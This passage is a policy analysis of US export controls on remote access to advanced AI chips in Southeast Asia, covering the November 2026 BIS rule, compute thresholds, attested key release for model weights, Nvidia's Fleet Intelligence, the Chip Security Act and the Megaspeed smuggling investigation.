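The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes chip sellers and data-centre operators responsible for this kind of checking. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, barred companies from exporting advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The 2023 rule did not expressly say whether that included renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia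 and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among these countries.

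Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's peak speed. BIS calculates it by doubling the number of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) the chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiplying by the bit length of the numbers involved. The bit length is included because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832.

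Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. It exceeds 12 million with 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice that amount every year without a licence.

Because TPP measures speed, the threshold limits how much computing power restricted companies can use at once, rather than over time. A restricted company could run 750 H100s all year, using 6.57 million chip-hours, and stay below the threshold. The biotechnology company's two-week job uses about a twentieth as many chip-hours, but it would need a licence if the company were restricted, because it runs 1,000 chips at once. Egan and Heim's running total of chip-hours would catch the year-long rental, so the two methods complement each other.

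The count also seems to combine all of a data centre's restricted customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each in the same building would together exceed the threshold, though neither would alone.

BIS expects a supplier to obtain the results of the data centre's own checks on its tenants, including whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a breach unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Suppliers must also tell buyers that they will need a licence if they later provide restricted companies with more than the threshold, according to Jones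 Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to examine a data centre's records closely, which gives data centres that want more chips a reason to keep good records.

Operators have their own duties. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips for local hospitals and then switches them to a restricted company, it needs a licence once it exceeds the threshold. National Law Review (2026) explains that access through an intermediary also counts. So does access by a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

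The rule does not cover rentals of chips in US data centres, because those chips have not been exported. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. An operator relying on this exemption would need a way to tell what its tenant's chips were doing.

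Operators that were already providing "significant" compute to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule text quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. The threat will have most effect on operators that plan to buy more American chips.

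BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access that Congress has not passed, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now treats an operator's switch to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chips within the country, even if the chips do not move. A court might accept the rule's requirements for selling chips but reject those for renting out chips already installed.

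BIS also says the 2023 rule already imposed part of the ban, by requiring a licence to export chips to a data centre where a restricted company would be the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review describes this as startling, because many companies in the region had believed their rentals were lawful.

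### One customer in four data centres

Suppose a restricted customer rents 200 H100s in each of four data centres, in Johor, Singapore, Batam and Bangkok. Each data centre has a different operator, and shared software links them so that jobs can move between them. The rule covers such "linked data centres", even if their only connection is digital.

Each chip's meter records only that chip's work. Each operator has a record of a 200-chip rental with an aggregate TPP of 3,166,400, about a quarter of the threshold. The four rentals total 12,665,600, which is 5.5% over the threshold. If the 200 chips at each site formed a separate cluster, an on-chip cap of 750 chips per cluster would not stop the customer either.

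Only someone with the records of all four sites can find the breach. The company that runs the shared software is the obvious candidate, because it has to know where each customer's jobs are to move them. If a chip seller asked each operator only about its own tenants, and not which other sites it was linked to, none of the four answers would show a breach. The customer could make the breach harder to find by renting through four subsidiaries. The records would then have to include each subsidiary's ultimate parent, and all four operators would have to identify that parent in the same way.

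In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem inside a single cluster. In their prototype, some violations by groups of AI agents became visible only when a central service compared the agents' records.

### Customers and chips outside the records

The rule does not appear to add up rentals at unlinked data centres, so if the four data centres have no link, a restricted customer could rent 750 H100s at each without anyone needing a licence. The total would be 3,000, almost four times the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers.

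Separation would hinder a customer that wanted to train one very large model, but it would matter much less to one that wanted to run many small experiments or provide an existing model to its users.

A regulator could close this gap by setting a limit for each customer across all providers, but someone would have to add up each customer's rentals. Ansari considers know-your-customer checks straightforward for a single provider and thinks the difficulty is coordination between providers. Providers compete, so they are unlikely to want to share their customer lists. They could instead report each restricted customer's total to a regulator, which would not need the customer's data or code. Even then, a provider in a country that doesn't require these reports could leave its rentals out.

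Chips that a company buys for its own use are a bigger gap. The company operates them itself, so no cloud provider can check its identity, set its quota or close its account. Models with published weights leave a similar gap, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them and no platform can refuse.

The proposed remedy is a chip registry. If a company owned 500 H100s and rented 400 more from two providers, a regulator with both the registry and the providers' reports could count all 900. The regulator could also compare the number of chips an operator owned with the number in its rental reports, and ask how the rest were being used.

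A registry would start out incomplete, because smugglers would not register the chips they already had. Its entries could also become wrong without anyone noticing. If a company in Johor sold its chips to a buyer in Shenzhen and reported nothing, the registry would still list them in Johor. To check the entry, the regulator would have to send an inspector or get proof of identity and location from the chips themselves.

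## The case for dividing the work: the device proves, the centre decides

Smugglers can deceive an inspector, too. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that an intermediary company in a smuggling scheme bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The complaint also alleges that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspections, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

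An inspector who counts servers may not notice a good replica, but a replica can't sign a challenge with the secret key that the manufacturer fuses into a real chip. Supporters of dividing the work want chips to sign evidence this way because an operator could use ordinary software to fake unsigned evidence.

Under this division, a central service would make the decision and impose any penalty, since it has the ownership papers and rental totals and can quickly correct its own mistakes.

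### Releasing a key to an approved machine

This division suits the model rule best because the developer can withhold the key to the encrypted weights until a machine proves that it is approved. Engineers call this *attested key release*.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a detailed design of this kind for running Kubernetes on confidential computing hardware. All three authors work for Confidential.ai, the company developing C8s, and they report no tests of how well it performs.

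Kubernetes groups programs into *pods*, which it starts together on one server. By default, C8s gives each pod its own protected area of memory. If the biotechnology company ran its licensed model this way, the process would be as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file on ordinary storage in Malaysia. It keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. The company's pod starts. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that the pod started with, and the pod creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, in its protected memory.
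3. The verifier sends the pod a random number. The pod replies with an attestation containing that number, the software fingerprint and a fingerprint of the pod's public key.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the hardware manufacturer, that the random number is the right one, that the software is on its list, and that the firmware is recent enough. It also checks that the program is an approved one, and that this program on this software may have this particular key.
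5. If everything passes, the verifier forwards the request to the developer's server, which checks the attestation again. The developer's server then encrypts the model's key with the pod's public key and sends it back.
6. The pod decrypts the key, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory.

The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old attestation. The public key's fingerprint prevents the operator from using a genuine attestation from an approved pod to get the developer to send the key somewhere else. The developer encrypts the key so that only the pod that produced the attestation can read it.

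An unapproved machine can copy the encrypted file but can't run it without the key. Breaking into the verifier wouldn't reveal the key, because the verifier handles only an encrypted copy. Asad and colleagues also offer a simpler mode for developers whose key-storage service cannot encrypt a key for a particular pod. In that mode, keys pass through the verifier's protected memory unencrypted, so an attacker inside the verifier could read each one in transit.

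However, C8s approves software, not individual machines. A smuggled server in Shenzhen with genuine chips and the approved software would produce the same fingerprint as a server in Johor. To restrict the weights to particular machines, the developer would have to check each chip's identity against a list before releasing the key. It could do this on its own server, since it has the final say on each release. It would still need other evidence of where those chips were.

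A developer also can't take a key back once a pod has it. C8s partly makes up for this with short-lived certificates. Each pod needs a certificate to communicate with other pods and must renew it every few hours by producing a new attestation. If the developer finds a flaw in an approved program and the cluster's owner removes the program from the list, a pod running it can't renew its certificate. The pod still has the weights in memory, but other pods won't connect to it after the certificate expires.

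### What chips would need to support

Attested key release depends on the hardware to keep the weights secret after they arrive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what that would require against the most capable attackers, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report. The standard is a draft from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from several AI companies.

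The draft's main requirements for AI chips are:

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| An identity key from the factory, in storage that the host server cannot read | The chip can prove which chip it is |
| Attestation signed with protected keys | The owner of the weights can check the chip's firmware before sending them |
| Control over its own memory | The host cannot read the weights, even with administrator rights |
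| Encrypted connections to other chips | Someone who taps a cable gets nothing readable |
| Tamper protection for the processing cores and memory | An attacker cannot easily reach the weights during computation, when they have to be unencrypted |
| Signature checks on firmware and on every program | A hacked host cannot load altered software |

Several of these are forms of device-side enforcement, since the chip has to reject unsigned programs and keep the host out of its memory. Under this division, the chip has to block attacks on the weights and on its own evidence as well as report, while people elsewhere decide who may use the model. The draft gives that decision to at least two authorised people, one of whom must have the highest clearance.

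Current chips fall short of this list. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Commercial designs also leave physical attacks out of the threats they defend against.

An attacker may also be able to combine approved operations. One operation that copies data and another that sends out results might each be harmless, but together they could leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that firmware could require operations to run in an approved order, or that developers could merge many small operations into one larger program and check that as a whole. They are unsure whether either method would work for training and everyday use.

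Chip makers need years to add such features. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but its draft lists whether suitable chips will be available by then as an open question.

The draft therefore also includes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the chip. Equipment at the edge of the protected network would physically limit how fast data could leave. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 231 days. These figures are illustrative, because the draft doesn't specify the limit.

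The draft describes a developer protecting models on its own network, which has no outside connections. The requirements for chips would be just as useful in a Malaysian data centre that rents to the public, but that data centre would have to stay connected to its customers.

### A policy signed in advance

In attested key release, the device supplies evidence and a central service acts on it. C8s also includes the reverse arrangement, in which the centre decides in advance which programs may run and each server enforces that decision.

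In an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, the scheduler and other management software control what each server runs, and the server cannot reject their instructions. An attacker who took over that software could start a second program beside the model and use it to read the weights.

Under C8s, the cluster's owner signs a list of approved programs, identifying each by a fingerprint of its contents. The verifier then signs the list and distributes it. When the management software orders a server to start a program, a small enforcement program on that server looks up the fingerprint in its local copy of the list and blocks the program if it isn't there. This check doesn't require a working connection to the management software.

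This server-level check is optional in C8s. By default, the check happens inside each pod. The pod's startup configuration can contain either a fixed list of programs or a customer's public key. With a public key, the customer can approve a new program by signing it, without changing the configuration. Asad and colleagues say that few workloads use these pod-level checks so far.

Asad and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controlled the management software could only disrupt the service, by stopping jobs or refusing to start them. The attacker could not read the weights, obtain keys or run an unapproved program. This partly answers the usual objection that central control works only if the scheduler can be trusted.

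But someone still has to sign the list. In C8s, the cluster's owner signs it and also checks the verifier by hand when installing it. This makes sense for a company that wants to protect its work from a cloud provider. If the rule is meant to restrict the owner, someone else has to hold the signing key. For example, the developer could sign the list of programs that may handle its weights, so that the Malaysian operator couldn't add to it.

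A signed list also works only for rules that someone can settle beforehand. It can't enforce the customer rule, because a program's fingerprint doesn't show who the customer is or how many chips they are using elsewhere.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects evidence about where chips are. It introduced the service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The operator installs a small open-source program on its servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program can read data but not change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

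Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes a dashboard that shows the operator where each chip is, how hard it is working, how much power it draws and whether it is overheating. It also shows the traffic between chips and whether all the servers have the same software and settings. Most of this is for running a data centre efficiently. Exame reports that Nvidia's location technology can estimate which country a chip is in from how quickly it exchanges messages with Nvidia's servers.

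On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. TecnoAndroid does not list this feature for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, though the agent runs on it. Smugglers have had longer to move these older chips, and without a signed attestation Nvidia has less reason to believe the data the agent sends from them.

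Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip or change how it runs. Nvidia says it made this choice to reassure customers who worry about hidden off-switches.

It is less clear what Nvidia itself can learn from the service. Jacobs writes that the company can see when its chips appear in forbidden regions. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. If so, some of the evidence may reach only the operator, the party a regulator wants to check.

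Jacobs thought the service was unlikely to reduce smuggling much, because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so Nvidia has some leverage over them.

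On 30 November, Nvidia announced the wider requirement for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing. These providers would use the tool in audits by US export officials. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin or exactly how it would verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

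CBS News reported that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by then. That is a substantial trial, but a single very large cluster can contain more chips.

Regular reports could still be much better than occasional counts. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, is under investigation over suspected chip diversion and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently defended his company's dealings with the firm by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. A count shows only where the chips were that day, and signed hourly reports could show whether they stayed there.

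### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* would legally require this kind of evidence-gathering for exported AI chips. Its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, introduced it in May 2025 and has since changed it considerably. In June 2026 he offered a new version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
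|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exported chips must have | Location verification | A reliable way to verify whether they have illegally gone to a country of concern |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule "may include" a duty to report when a check cannot rule out diversion |
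| Disabling chips | Officials must study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function | Nothing in the text directs officials to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Changes to hardware | Not addressed | Nothing in the text directs officials to require them for location checks |

The June amendment accepts several ways of checking. Inspectors could audit a site or take an inventory, or a trusted server could time a chip's replies. A US company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, could periodically confirm that all the chips are accounted for, provided it keeps them under continuous and secure control. The amendment calls these confirmations "attestations", although they come from a company rather than a chip. The Secretary could also accept any other method that gives "significant confidence".

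An exporter could therefore comply without the chip itself supplying any evidence. The text also lets the Secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would provide much of the registry that central control needs. The amendment covers only AI chips for data centres and exempts those in the US.

The 2026 text makes the reporting duty optional, but it might catch more cases than the duty in the 2025 bill if officials adopted it. Suppose 40 of an operator's 1,000 chips in Johor stop responding. Under the 2025 bill, the licence holder would have to report this only if it received credible information that something was wrong, and the chips' failure to respond might not be enough. Under the 2026 text, officials could require a report if nobody could confirm where the 40 chips were after a reasonable time for repairs.

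The exclusion of kill switches is narrow. It prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require one, but it doesn't forbid the government from doing so, and it leaves the Secretary's other powers intact. The Secretary would also have to review possible improvements within two years and then once a year for three more years, and could make some of them compulsory.

The bill has moved quickly through Congress since the autumn. By mid-November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Unnamed sources told Eastland that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval for adding it to the final package, and that the bill had changed very little. Congress had not yet released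 the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

If the final text keeps the June deadlines and becomes law in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to report on possible methods by July 2027, propose regulations by September and finish them by December.

### Whether it is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, objects that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this objection in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion column urging Congress to leave the bill out of the defence package.

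The June text largely answers the infeasibility objection because it allows site audits and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. Nvidia's conduct also weakens the objection. Eastland notes that Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, yet the company later announced it would require Fleet Intelligence abroad.

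It is fairer to criticise the software as untested. Fleet Intelligence collects reports from 100,000 chips, but their operators were willing to install it. Nvidia has published no test of how often it would catch an operator that was trying to hide something. As TecnoAndroid points out, the number of chips covered doesn't measure how well the service prevents diversion.

The Townhall column also argues that foreign customers may avoid American chips if the rules become too burdensome. It compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. The column adds that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

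The satellite case is a good reason for caution, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence. They cover sales inside China, where export controls already block the best American chips, so they are a poor guide to whether a buyer in Malaysia would reject an Nvidia chip because it had to report its location. The June text also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they would put an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions.

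### Adding up a customer's chips

Location evidence does not help much with the customer rule, but a divided system could use other evidence from the chips to check part of an operator's records. Suppose an operator reports that a restricted customer is renting 700 H100s, which is under the limit of about 750. If 1,000 chips sign statements that they are working on that customer's job, a central service can detect that the report is false. Signed chip identities would also prevent an operator from presenting the same 700 chips as evidence for two rentals.

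But the chips can't confirm the customer's name. In C8s's server-level option, the signed evidence includes an identifier for each pod, but that identifier comes from the cluster's own management software. An operator could split the job in two and record the second half under a hospital's name. The central service would need payment records or some other outside evidence to detect this.

### Turning evidence into a penalty

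The 40 chips in Johor that stopped reporting might have lost power, a technician might have removed the agent by mistake, or someone might have put the chips on a truck. Fleet Intelligence can alert people to the problem, but if the chips are now in Shenzhen, they will work as well as before. Evidence affects a machine only if a central service controls something that the machine or its owner needs.

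| What the centre can withhold | Effect on the machine | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The key to a model's weights | It cannot run that model | The next time it starts |
| A certificate for the cluster's internal network | Other machines will not connect to it | Within hours |
| An offline licence | The chip halts | When its current licences run out, in days or months |
| Partner status or future chips | None on chips already delivered | From the next order |

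Keys are the strongest of these for the model rule, but they don't stop the 40 chips from running other software, including models with published weights. Licences would stop the chips whatever they were running, but would require the firmware that Petrie proposed. Nvidia currently relies mainly on control over future sales, which matters only to customers that want more chips.

Dividing the work also means that a job can start only if the chip produces a valid attestation and the central service is running with the right lists. For example, if an operator updated the startup software on 1,000 servers before anyone added the new software's fingerprint to the verifier's list, the verifier would reject all 1,000.

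Asad and colleagues run at least two copies of the verifier for this reason. If every copy failed at once, existing pods would keep working until their certificates expired, but no new pod could join. The verifier's signing key would also be lost, because it exists only in protected memory. The operator would have to set up a new verifier, and every pod would have to prove itself again.

Even when everything works, each pod in C8s's default arrangement needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory, and two pods can't share a chip unless the hardware can divide it into separate partitions. On some cloud services, pods take tens of seconds longer to start. The biotechnology company would hardly notice the delay on a two-week job, but a business that starts thousands of short jobs a day would. An operator can limit these drawbacks by running only sensitive jobs on protected servers.

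## Can the operator of the cluster be trusted?

An operator that protects only its sensitive jobs also decides which jobs are sensitive. That does little harm if the rule is meant to restrain a tenant, because an honest operator will help enforce it. But if the rule must restrain the operator, every control it administers is in doubt. The three positions differ first on whom the rule must restrain. Egan and Heim, who want cloud companies to check their customers, are mostly worried about tenants, whereas flexHEG's designers also had rival states in mind.

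### A dishonest tenant

Suppose the biotechnology company hides that its parent company is in Shanghai and rents 1,000 chips from an operator that follows the rules. A firmware rule about which country the chips can run in wouldn't stop the job, because the chips never leave Johor. An offline licence wouldn't stop it either, because the licence doesn't name the tenant. Central control works best here because the operator has the contract, the payments and the job records, and can cancel the job as soon as it learns about the parent. Signed reports from the chips would add little, since the operator has no reason to falsify its own count.

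Tom's Hardware describes a rental in which the only concern was the tenant. Four people flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying hard drives with tens of terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre, with at most 2,400 Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade ministry looked into the report, though the rental apparently broke no local law. If the servers had held 2,400 H100s, their aggregate TPP would have been about 38 million, more than three times the threshold that the US set in November 2026. An operator checking for large uploads from China would have missed data carried in on hard drives, but would still have had a record of the rental in its accounts.

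An honest operator can also be fooled by false documents, and no chip can correct that mistake. The case for central control only partly applies to the model rule, because a tenant with administrator rights on its rented servers could copy unencrypted weights before the operator noticed. The developer would therefore still want to release its decryption key only to an approved program.

### A careless operator

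A careless operator accepts a customer's papers unread or leaves a former employee's account open, but doesn't intend to help anyone cheat. Central control is weak here because much of it consists of tasks that staff can skip. Dividing the work is safer because the developer's server refuses any unapproved machine. A careless operator also has no motive to tamper, so even ordinary reporting software is useful, provided someone notices when the reports stop.

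Enforcing the customer rule still depends on someone reading the paperwork, and the best-known example of possible carelessness involves a seller. Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation, won Nvidia's approval within four days and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. (Alice Huang is a former Megaspeed executive.) In The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asks whether Nvidia knew its client. Four days is a short time to trace a new company's owners across several countries, though a quick approval doesn't prove that the check was poor.

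### A dishonest operator

An operator that wants to break the rule can edit the scheduler's records, register a restricted tenant under a hospital's name and remove any reporting software. If that operator also runs the control layer, a regulator cannot rely on the layer to detect violations and can only compare the operator's records with those of others, such as customs offices and electricity suppliers.

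Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, and he spoke of "sources of leakages" between the company and its customers, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* quotes him placing the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". His admission is more credible because Nvidia has a commercial reason to play smuggling down, but he didn't identify any operator that took part.

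Huang also said that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, which had blocked some of the attempts. Data centres often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

This fits badly with Nvidia's earlier assurance, reported by Thairath Online, that its inspections had accounted for every chip on site. Thairath Online also described Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's chip imports did not match its data-centre capacity. Boxes in storage could be an innocent explanation for the mismatch, since unplugged chips need no capacity, but they would also make it easy to conceal missing chips.

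The US government has not announced charges against Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments: Commerce began investigating in 2024, US agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check in June 2025, and Justice then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added the company to its trade blacklist. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the reason as a "significant risk" that the companies on the new list were, or would become, involved in diversion. The evidence is therefore of several different kinds:

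| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People have smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China | Huang conceded this to the Senate |
| Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections | Huang's account |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | The Commerce Department's judgement |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Allegation under investigation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has found no proof |

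In other cases, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the joint statement. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the schemes US authorities uncovered involved removing chips from servers after an inspection.

A rule-maker needs something that an operator like that can't edit. Attested key release still protects a model's weights, because the operator controls neither the developer's server nor the chip's signing key. Boxed chips are a problem for the country rule, though, because a chip can't sign anything without power. Reports would begin only when someone plugged the chip in, and a smuggler could do that in Shenzhen without installing the reporting software.

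A chip that needed an offline licence would stay off in Shenzhen until someone supplied one. A dishonest operator could email a licence there, but the regulator could refuse to license any chip its inspectors had not been able to see. The only penalty Nvidia imposed on Megaspeed for the unopened boxes was to stop selling it more chips. With licensing, the regulator could also have refused to license the chips already in the boxes, which is an advantage of enforcement on the chip.

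The rule on which customers may use the chips is harder to enforce when the operator is dishonest. Signed evidence doesn't show who is using the chips, so the operator can keep lying about it until an outsider finds the customer's payments.

### A state that protects the operator

In late November 2026, Bloomberg found that two companies at a Shanghai data centre had named restricted Nvidia hardware in their loan documents. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, one company pledged a GB300 rack, a cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, to secure a loan of 96 million yuan. The other described a GB200 server when borrowing 90 million yuan from a leasing firm that a Shanghai government agency wholly owns. Shipping either product to China without a US licence has always been illegal.

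It is unclear how the hardware got there. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips to the site. A loan from a local agency's firm also does not prove that the Chinese government arranged the purchase. But documents for Chinese regulators included the first company's rack and its serial number, so the people involved evidently did not fear that the regulators would confiscate it.

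Most measures that work against a dishonest operator fail in this setting. American inspectors can't enter the building, and no local court will order the operator to open its records. Threatening to stop selling chips has little effect on a buyer that already gets them through intermediaries. The owner can also disconnect the chips from any server that checks their location.

Records can still help find the leak. Bloomberg typed the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built it. Gigabyte declined to name the original buyer. A regulator with a chip registry would already have the buyer's name, though it couldn't recover the rack.

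Of the three arrangements, only a lock inside the chip could stop the rack from running at all, since withholding a key would only keep particular models off it. However, a state can give engineers a laboratory, years to break the lock and as many chips as they need to destroy along the way. The lock therefore has to be strongest against a state, and the simple firmware that could be ready soonest was not designed to resist one.

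### Chips that nobody has declared

All four cases assume that someone knows the cluster exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three problems: keeping known facilities within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to known facilities, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They conclude that finding those chips becomes unmanageable before the other two problems do as the compute needed for a violation falls.

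Koopmanschap and Barten start from estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That figure is a guess, and a chip that public sources can't trace isn't necessarily hidden, let alone smuggled.

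Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't locate it. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Smaller ones are harder to find because they start to look like other buildings:

| Size, in H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building this small |
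| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can usually detect the largest of these but probably not the other two. Electricity records have the same weakness, since millions of commercial customers in the US use about as much power as a 100-chip site. The US threshold for restricted customers is equivalent to 758 H100s, so a hidden cluster could exceed it and still be less than a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect. If the owner concealed the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

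The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of satellite images. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four smaller ones, and four failures are very few to generalise from. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public.

A central control layer can't reach undeclared chips, and neither can licensing firmware or a reporting agent that the owner has to install. A lock built in at the factory would work wherever the chip went, but it wouldn't cover the 20 million existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips, which inspectors could track from the factory. If that worked, the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, and any chips it missed would gradually become obsolete.

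### Can whoever holds the off switch be trusted?

The more control a rule-maker has over chips in other people's buildings, the more those people have to trust the rule-maker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor.

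In its notice, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the Chinese regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The regulator may have had other motives, such as promoting Chinese chips, but public debate in Washington had given it a reason for suspicion before any law required such a feature.

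Days later, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which objects to controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent. It lists systems that use Nvidia's chips, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., who called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An attacker who took over a control that worked on every chip could cause far more damage than one who broke into a single data centre.

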